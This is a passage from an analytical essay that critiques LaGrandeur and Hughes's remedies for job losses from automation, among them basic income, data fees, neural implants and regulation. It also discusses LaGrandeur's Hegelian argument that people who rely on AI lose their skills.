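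The OECD modeled a similar swap for Finland, France, Italy and Britain in 2017. A basic income that cost no more than the benefits and tax allowances it replaced would have been well below the poverty line in all four countries, and many existing claimants would have lost money. Governments could protect them by keeping the larger benefits alongside the basic income, but that would use up much of the saving and require caseworkers again.

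LaGrandeur and Hughes directly address the objection that a basic income would cost too much. The Economist put the cost of a Swiss proposal at about SFr197 billion a year, or 30% of GDP, and called it "absurdly expensive". Swiss voters rejected the proposal in June 2016 by more than three to one. LaGrandeur and Hughes reply that even if the figure is right, governments could find new revenue, for instance from fees on internet companies.

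LaGrandeur and Hughes could have given a better reply, that the gross cost of a basic income overstates the burden. The Swiss government estimated the gross cost at SFr208 billion, but it expected to recover about 128 billion from the wages of people who also received the payment, and 55 billion from the benefits it would replace. That left roughly 25 billion to fund. But recovering money from wages is still a tax, and it weakens the incentive to work that LaGrandeur and Hughes want to strengthen.

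Paying $870 a month to about 270 million adults in the United States would cost $2.8 trillion a year. The three kinds of program LaGrandeur and Hughes name cost less than $200 billion a year when unemployment is low. Almost all the rest would have to come from taxes or the fees.

### Fees for personal data

LaGrandeur and Hughes credit the idea of fees to Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier proposed automatic small payments between people for music and other work posted online. LaGrandeur and Hughes propose that companies pay instead. Google's translation software learned from millions of translations by people who were not paid for them, and data miners profit from records of what everyone does online. The two write that an algorithm could credit people each time a company used their data, and that "all those little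 bits add up".

Payments for data would be small. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earned about $196 billion from advertising worldwide in 2025, less than half of it from the United States and Canada. Even if American advertising had brought in half, or $98 billion, dividing all of it among 270 million adults would give each about $363 a year, or $30 a month. A 5% fee on that revenue would yield $1.50 a month per adult, compared with $870 in the draft's example of a basic income. Dividing the revenue from all internet advertising sold in the United States in 2024, about $259 billion, would give each adult only $80 a month.

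So the fees can't answer The Economist's objection. They might still be fair, but that depends on who gets the money. If each person earned according to what companies made from their data, the well-off would probably earn most, because advertisers pay more to reach people who can spend. A clerk's data would lose value at about the time the clerk was laid off and needed the money. Paying everyone equally would avoid this, but it would abandon the idea that companies are paying each person for their own property.

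LaGrandeur and Hughes cite Alaska as a precedent. The state pays residents a yearly dividend, $1,000 in 2025, from the earnings of an investment fund it built up with part of its oil and mineral income. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, though more people worked part time. Their finding supports LaGrandeur and Hughes's position on work incentives. Alaska is a weaker model for data payments because the state owned the oil and could set terms for anyone who wanted to drill, whereas no public body owns people's browsing records. One person's records are also worth little until a company combines them with millions of others.

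Companies have begun paying for the text that trains AI systems, and most of the money goes to whoever controls a large collection of it. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years. Google reportedly agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year for access to posts that Reddit's users had written for free. Authors did better in September 2025, when Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. But the settlement was over pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, which needs no payment. Divided equally among American adults, the settlement would have come to a single payment of less than $6 each.

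### Cheap technology and free code

In their fourth proposal, LaGrandeur and Hughes call for subsidies so that poor and displaced workers can afford the technology they need to retrain. They also want more research into cheap devices for poor regions, such as wind-up radios, the XO laptop from the charity One Laptop per Child, and the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Companies would pay for this through fees on open-source code, which programmers publish for anyone to use.

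Cheap hardware alone does not guarantee better learning. In Peru, Julián Cristia and colleagues compared rural schools that received XO laptops with schools that didn't and found no improvement in mathematics or language scores after about 15 months.

LaGrandeur and Hughes use the story of Azer Koçulu to show how much companies depend on free code. Koçulu had published a package called "kik", and he refused to give up the name when the messaging company Kik wanted it. In LaGrandeur and Hughes's account, he then deleted his code and programmers around the world could not do their jobs. Koçulu withdrew more than 250 packages in March 2016, after npm, the private company that ran the repository, gave Kik the name. The package whose removal caused the trouble was "left-pad", eleven lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Npm restored it within hours.

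The episode shows how much software can depend on one unpaid person, but it is a poor argument for a fee. Programmers had downloaded left-pad about 2.5 million times in the previous month, so even one cent per download would have cost them $25,000 a month for eleven lines that any of them could have written. Companies would have kept their own copies or written a replacement. A compulsory fee would also conflict with open-source licenses, which let anyone use the code without paying, so governments would have to impose it as a tax. Koçulu did ask Kik for $30,000, but for the package name, not for the use of his code. He said he withdrew his packages because npm was private land on which companies had more power than the people who wrote the code.

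### Who owns the machines

Gutierrez makes a similar complaint, that most of the book's contributors take private ownership of the machines for granted. He asks what work would mean if humanity owned the machines in common. He also faults the book for neglecting the poor majority in the global South. The proposal for cheap technology at least includes those people, though as users of machines that somebody else designs and sells.

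The other proposals mostly leave ownership unchanged. A six-hour day shortens the time people work for the owner, and a basic income is funded by taxing the proceeds. Fees on data go further, because they rest on a claim that the public already owns part of what the companies use. In his chapter, *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Technological Unemployment with Unconditional Basic Income*, Santens extends that claim from data to technology in general, which he treats as wealth that everyone helped to create. But neither he nor LaGrandeur and Hughes would give the public any control over the machines.

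Alaska comes nearest to what Gutierrez has in mind because its fund owns shares in companies around the world, so Alaskans already hold a small stake in the firms that own the machines. LaGrandeur and Hughes don't mention this. Alaska draws about 5% of its fund's value each year. At that rate, paying every American adult $870 a month would take a fund of about $56 trillion, more than half the value of the US stock market.

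## Merging with machines, and the servant who overtakes the master

For the longer run, LaGrandeur and Hughes place their main hope for new jobs in neural implants, devices placed in the brain to link it with computers or improve memory. In *Robots and Unemployment in the Early Twenty-First Century*, they suggest that people with implants could work so closely with smart machines that new kinds of jobs would appear, ones that "we have a hard time even imagining now".

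### Jobs for people with implants

LaGrandeur and Hughes discuss two brain implants. One is a mesh of very fine plastic-coated wires. Charles Lieber's team at Harvard rolled it up inside a syringe and injected it into the brains of mice, where it unrolled, bonded with the brain cells within a few weeks, and carried signals to and from outside equipment. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, calls such a device "neural lace". The other is a memory prosthesis from Theodore Berger's team at the University of Southern California. It is a chip that does the work of a damaged hippocampus, the part of the brain that turns short-term memories into long-term ones. LaGrandeur and Hughes suggest that someone with both implants could think faster, remember more and qualify for jobs that don't yet exist.

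Their draft describes injecting the mesh through an artery in the neck as easy. In *Are We Ready for Direct Brain Links to Machines and Each Other?* (2021), LaGrandeur more accurately writes that Lieber hoped to use that route eventually. Neuralink instead used a robot to sew flexible threads into the brain through a hole in the skull.

The economic argument doesn't show that implants would create jobs. If an implant let one bookkeeper do the work of three, some bookkeepers would lose their jobs unless demand for bookkeeping tripled. To create jobs, implants would have to let people do something that customers want and that software can't do more cheaply alone. LaGrandeur and Hughes don't give an example of such work.

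LaGrandeur and Hughes acknowledge that people may refuse to have the implants. They add that even if people accept them, implants would not close the gap between rich and poor, which they consider the more important problem. Thomas Philbeck, a philosopher who wrote another chapter of the book, expects the gap to widen if biotechnology becomes the only way to acquire the skills for well-paid work.

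Ten years after the draft, implants are still medical devices. China approved one called NEO in March 2026, and in July a Shanghai hospital implanted it in a man who had lost much of the use of his hand in a car accident, according to Liu Qiyu's article *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). NEO reads signals from just outside the brain's protective membrane and uses them to drive an external device that moves the hand. Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum* (2026) reports that around 120 people in China have lived with an implant for more than a month. Neuralink had enrolled more than 20 trial patients by July but lacked commercial approval in the United States, according to *China Conducts World's First Commercial Brain Chip Surgery* (2026).

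Casey Harrell, who has the paralyzing disease ALS, already works full time with the help of an implant from the University of California, Davis, that turns his brain signals into speech. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, gives its speed as 56 words a minute, a little over a third of the pace of ordinary conversation. The implant is a great help to Harrell, but it restores an ability his colleagues already have. LaGrandeur and Hughes were hoping for implants that give healthy people abilities nobody has now.

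### Hegel's master and servant

LaGrandeur took a darker view of merging with machines in a talk called "AI: From Human Imitation to Human Subjugation?", which opened an IEET series on the future of work on February 1, almost certainly in 2022. The summary in AI and Faith's *‘Reverse Mimesis’* omits the year but mentions a worship service on February 20, which was a Sunday in 2022. LaGrandeur predicted that machines would displace more people from jobs and regulate more of what people do, rather than rebel as they do in the *Terminator* films. He thought Hegel had described this process best.

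In Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people fight for recognition, and the one who fears death gives in and becomes the servant. The master enjoys what the servant makes but is not satisfied by recognition from someone the master does not respect. The servant gains self-understanding by working on things and seeing the results.

LaGrandeur keeps the reversal but changes its cause. In his version, masters initially use their superior skills and power to make others work for them. If they rely on their servants too much, they become bad at the tasks that made them dominant, while the servants get better through practice and eventually take over.

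This version suits machines better than the original does, because software can outperform people without understanding itself. It is also easier to test, since researchers can measure whether people lose skills. But it leaves out Hegel's idea that people come to understand themselves through work, which is the part that matters most to someone without a job. If he is right, people who lose their work also lose something that a basic income can't replace.

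### Brainwave caps and automated hiring

LaGrandeur's most striking example is the monitoring of workers' brains in China, which he takes from a 2018 report in the South China Morning Post. At least a dozen firms were reportedly fitting caps or helmets with sensors that read brainwaves, and software checked the data for signs of rage, anxiety or depression. At Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric, managers used the results to adjust the pace of production and the length of breaks. A Shanghai company said drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line wore its sensors, which sounded an alarm in the cab if a driver's attention lapsed.

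LaGrandeur concludes from the monitoring that "the machines use humans to do work". But the factory's managers decided to use the caps, and the company expected to profit from them. LaGrandeur had made much the same point in 2021, when he argued that firms wanted profit at least as much as safety. His evidence was a gain of about two billion yuan that he attributed to Hangzhou Zhongheng. The newspaper credited it to another company, State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power, and brain sensors alone are unlikely to have produced it. Scalp sensors pick up faint signals that a worker's muscle movements easily drown out, so the caps may not have measured emotions well.

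The talk's other main example is automated hiring, which LaGrandeur thinks reduces people to data points and misses personal qualities such as being easy to work with. Here too, an employer uses a machine on an applicant, who has less power.

The recruiter's position is closer to LaGrandeur's version of Hegel. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters who use generative AI, found signs that they were losing skill at judging applicants, the core of their job. Some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of the work without AI, but others used ChatGPT to learn about the jobs they were filling. The study relied on recruiters' own accounts of their skills and did not measure whether they chose worse candidates.

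### From willing users to reluctant ones

LaGrandeur uses the term "reverse mimesis" for people having to imitate machines that were built to imitate people. Once a machine becomes better than people at a human ability, people have to become more like the machine to keep up. Job applicants already do a mild version of this when they fill their résumés with keywords because software will read them first, and the extreme version is an implant. LaGrandeur attributes the case for merging with machines to Musk and to the technologists Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks, who see it as the only way for people to avoid becoming obsolete.

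The 2017 chapter described implants as an opportunity for "those willing" to have them. In the later talk, LaGrandeur warned that people would have to take parts of their inventions into themselves "or risk losing jobs". He had explained why in 2021, drawing on the bioethicist Adam Briggle. An implant that helps someone compete with machines also helps that person compete with other people, who will then feel they need one too.

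Suppose ten people apply for one job, and one of them has an implant that makes her a faster analyst. The other nine can have the operation or fall behind. If they all have it, the employer gets a faster analyst, but ten people have had brain surgery and their chances of getting the job are no better than before. Implants could still benefit workers as a group if they created enough new jobs, which is why the missing step in the 2017 argument matters so much.

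Competition has always pushed people to adopt new tools, and few job seekers today can manage without a phone. But people can put a phone down. An implant requires surgery, may be hard to remove, and could give an employer access to what is going on in a worker's head. LaGrandeur also quotes a patient who was treated for depression with electrical brain stimulation and wondered how much of the resulting thinking was their own.

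LaGrandeur never turned against the technology altogether. *The Promise and Peril of Digital Brain Enhancement* (2022), the abstract of another talk, still lists competing with AI for jobs among the possible benefits. In *The Promise and Peril of Emerging Technology for Brain Enhancement* (2024), he supports continued development as long as it is careful, and repeats the warning about coercion. He describes telling his students about a technique that uses a battery and two wet sponges to pass a weak electric current through the scalp, and that may improve memory. Many were eager to try it at home even after discussing its unknown long-term effects, and some immediately searched for kits. Their eagerness casts some doubt on the 2017 worry that people would refuse to enhance their brains, although this technique is much easier to accept than an operation.

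It is still unclear who would pay for enhancements. The philosopher Walter Veit suggested that employers would buy them for their staff. LaGrandeur replies that only large, rich companies could afford to, and that they would choose carefully which employees got them. Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache proposed government subsidies, which LaGrandeur thinks the public would resist, as he says it resisted basic income in Switzerland and Finland. He writes that resistance cut Finland's trial short, but the trial ran for its full two years. If public resistance rules out subsidies for implants, it also counts against the basic income that LaGrandeur himself proposed with Hughes.

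### Rules for implants and for AI

In the talk, LaGrandeur proposes regulation and suggests three models for it. Researchers could sign a shared statement of ethical standards like the Montreal Declaration, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others drew up for AI. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has proposed a global institute for justice in innovation, which would license companies to distribute enhancements and make sure they did so fairly. Bostrom's approach would restrict access to the key materials for implants to make it harder for rogue producers to enter the market.

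None of these would do much about coercion. A statement of ethics binds only the researchers who sign it, and the pressure on workers comes from employers and rival applicants. Buchanan's institute could add to that pressure, because people would have less excuse for going without an implant if everyone could get one. Licensing materials works best when they are rare and have few other uses, as with weapons-grade uranium, but an implant maker needs metals, plastics and chips that electronics firms buy every day.

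In May 2021, LaGrandeur pointed out that politicians lacked the will to strictly enforce existing treaties, such as those on nuclear weapons. That December, in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement and Ferrando's Philosophical Posthumanism*, he called for international regulation similar to the rules on nuclear and chemical weapons, but did not say how it would avoid the same weak enforcement.

A year earlier, in his 2020 paper on regulating AI, LaGrandeur had been much more cautious about government. He wanted regulation to start with consumers, who should resist handing every decision to a machine, and inventors, who should drop projects that are too risky. He praised the geneticist George Church for keeping an ethics expert on his research team. Companies and professional bodies would come next, and government would be a last resort because officials often know too little about the technology.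 His example was a 2017 European Union report suggesting a form of legal personhood for robots, which 156 experts criticized in a letter. But he accepted that some outside regulation would be necessary, and asked why AI should not have something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies that aircraft are safe.

An FAA for AI might catch a hiring program that discriminates, but it would do little about job losses. The FAA checks that a plane can fly safely with two pilots instead of three, but it doesn't address the third pilot's loss of work. Similarly, software that replaces clerks may be working as intended. The paper also recommends eight ethical themes that Harvard researchers drew from 36 documents on AI principles, including privacy, fairness and human control of technology, but none is specifically about employment.

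Laws aimed at employers deal with coercion more directly. In 2006, Wisconsin made it illegal to require anyone to have a microchip implant. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU ban would rule out the factory caps but allow an alarm that keeps a train driver awake. A ban on requiring implants would still let an employer promote whoever worked fastest, so it would reduce the pressure to get one but not remove it.

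### How much the history of servitude explains

The old stories about artificial servants had little influence on LaGrandeur's first arguments about jobs. The draft of the 2017 chapter relies on economists, business forecasts and labor history, and never mentions the artificial slave. In the 2012 excerpt on artificial slaves, LaGrandeur worried about military AI, not employment.

The 2020 paper joins the two subjects, moving from ancient and Renaissance servants to automated hiring and lost jobs. LaGrandeur notes there that Friar Bacon's brass head was supposed to lecture on philosophy more easily than any professor, so Bacon, a scholar, was building his own replacement. The talk makes the connection explicit through Hegel. The forecast of job losses doesn't depend on these stories, which can't show how many jobs will go or how soon. But the kind of remedy does change. The 2017 proposals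 give people money, free time or cheaper tools, while the talk is about controlling what people build and how much they depend on it. Some of that change may reflect the move from jobs in general to implants.

Hegel's story, like the older ones, fits a workplace poorly because it has two parties and a workplace has at least three. An insurance company that replaces a claims clerk with software has exchanged one servant for another. If its staff later forget how to assess claims, the company will depend on the software and its seller. The company might deserve that, but the clerk still won't get the job back. Bacon's case is unusual because the maker and the displaced worker are the same person.

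The best reply is to treat society as a whole as the master. If nobody at any insurance company can assess a claim without software, employers and workers have all become dependent on it, whoever owned the machines at the start. This reply needs evidence that people who use AI lose their skills.

The best-known study looked at doctors who search for precancerous growths in the bowel. After AI assistance became routine, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists good reasons for caution. The study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives a stricter test, comparing how well people decide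 after the help is removed with how well they would have decided had they never had it. The doctors' earlier results are a poor estimate of the latter, because other things changed in the meantime.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment with a similar result. People solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant available and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone, although they may already have been weaker at the puzzles. How much people kept reasoning for themselves mattered more than how often they asked for help. If that holds for real jobs, dependence is not inevitable, and an employer could limit it by having staff attempt a case before they see the software's answer.

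A society can also lose skills if beginners never learn them. The recent fall in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI could be an early sign of this. If AI is the cause and firms go on hiring fewer beginners, in twenty years they may have few experienced people who can tell when the software is wrong. Employers would then suffer from dependence on the software too, but long after the graduates they didn't hire.
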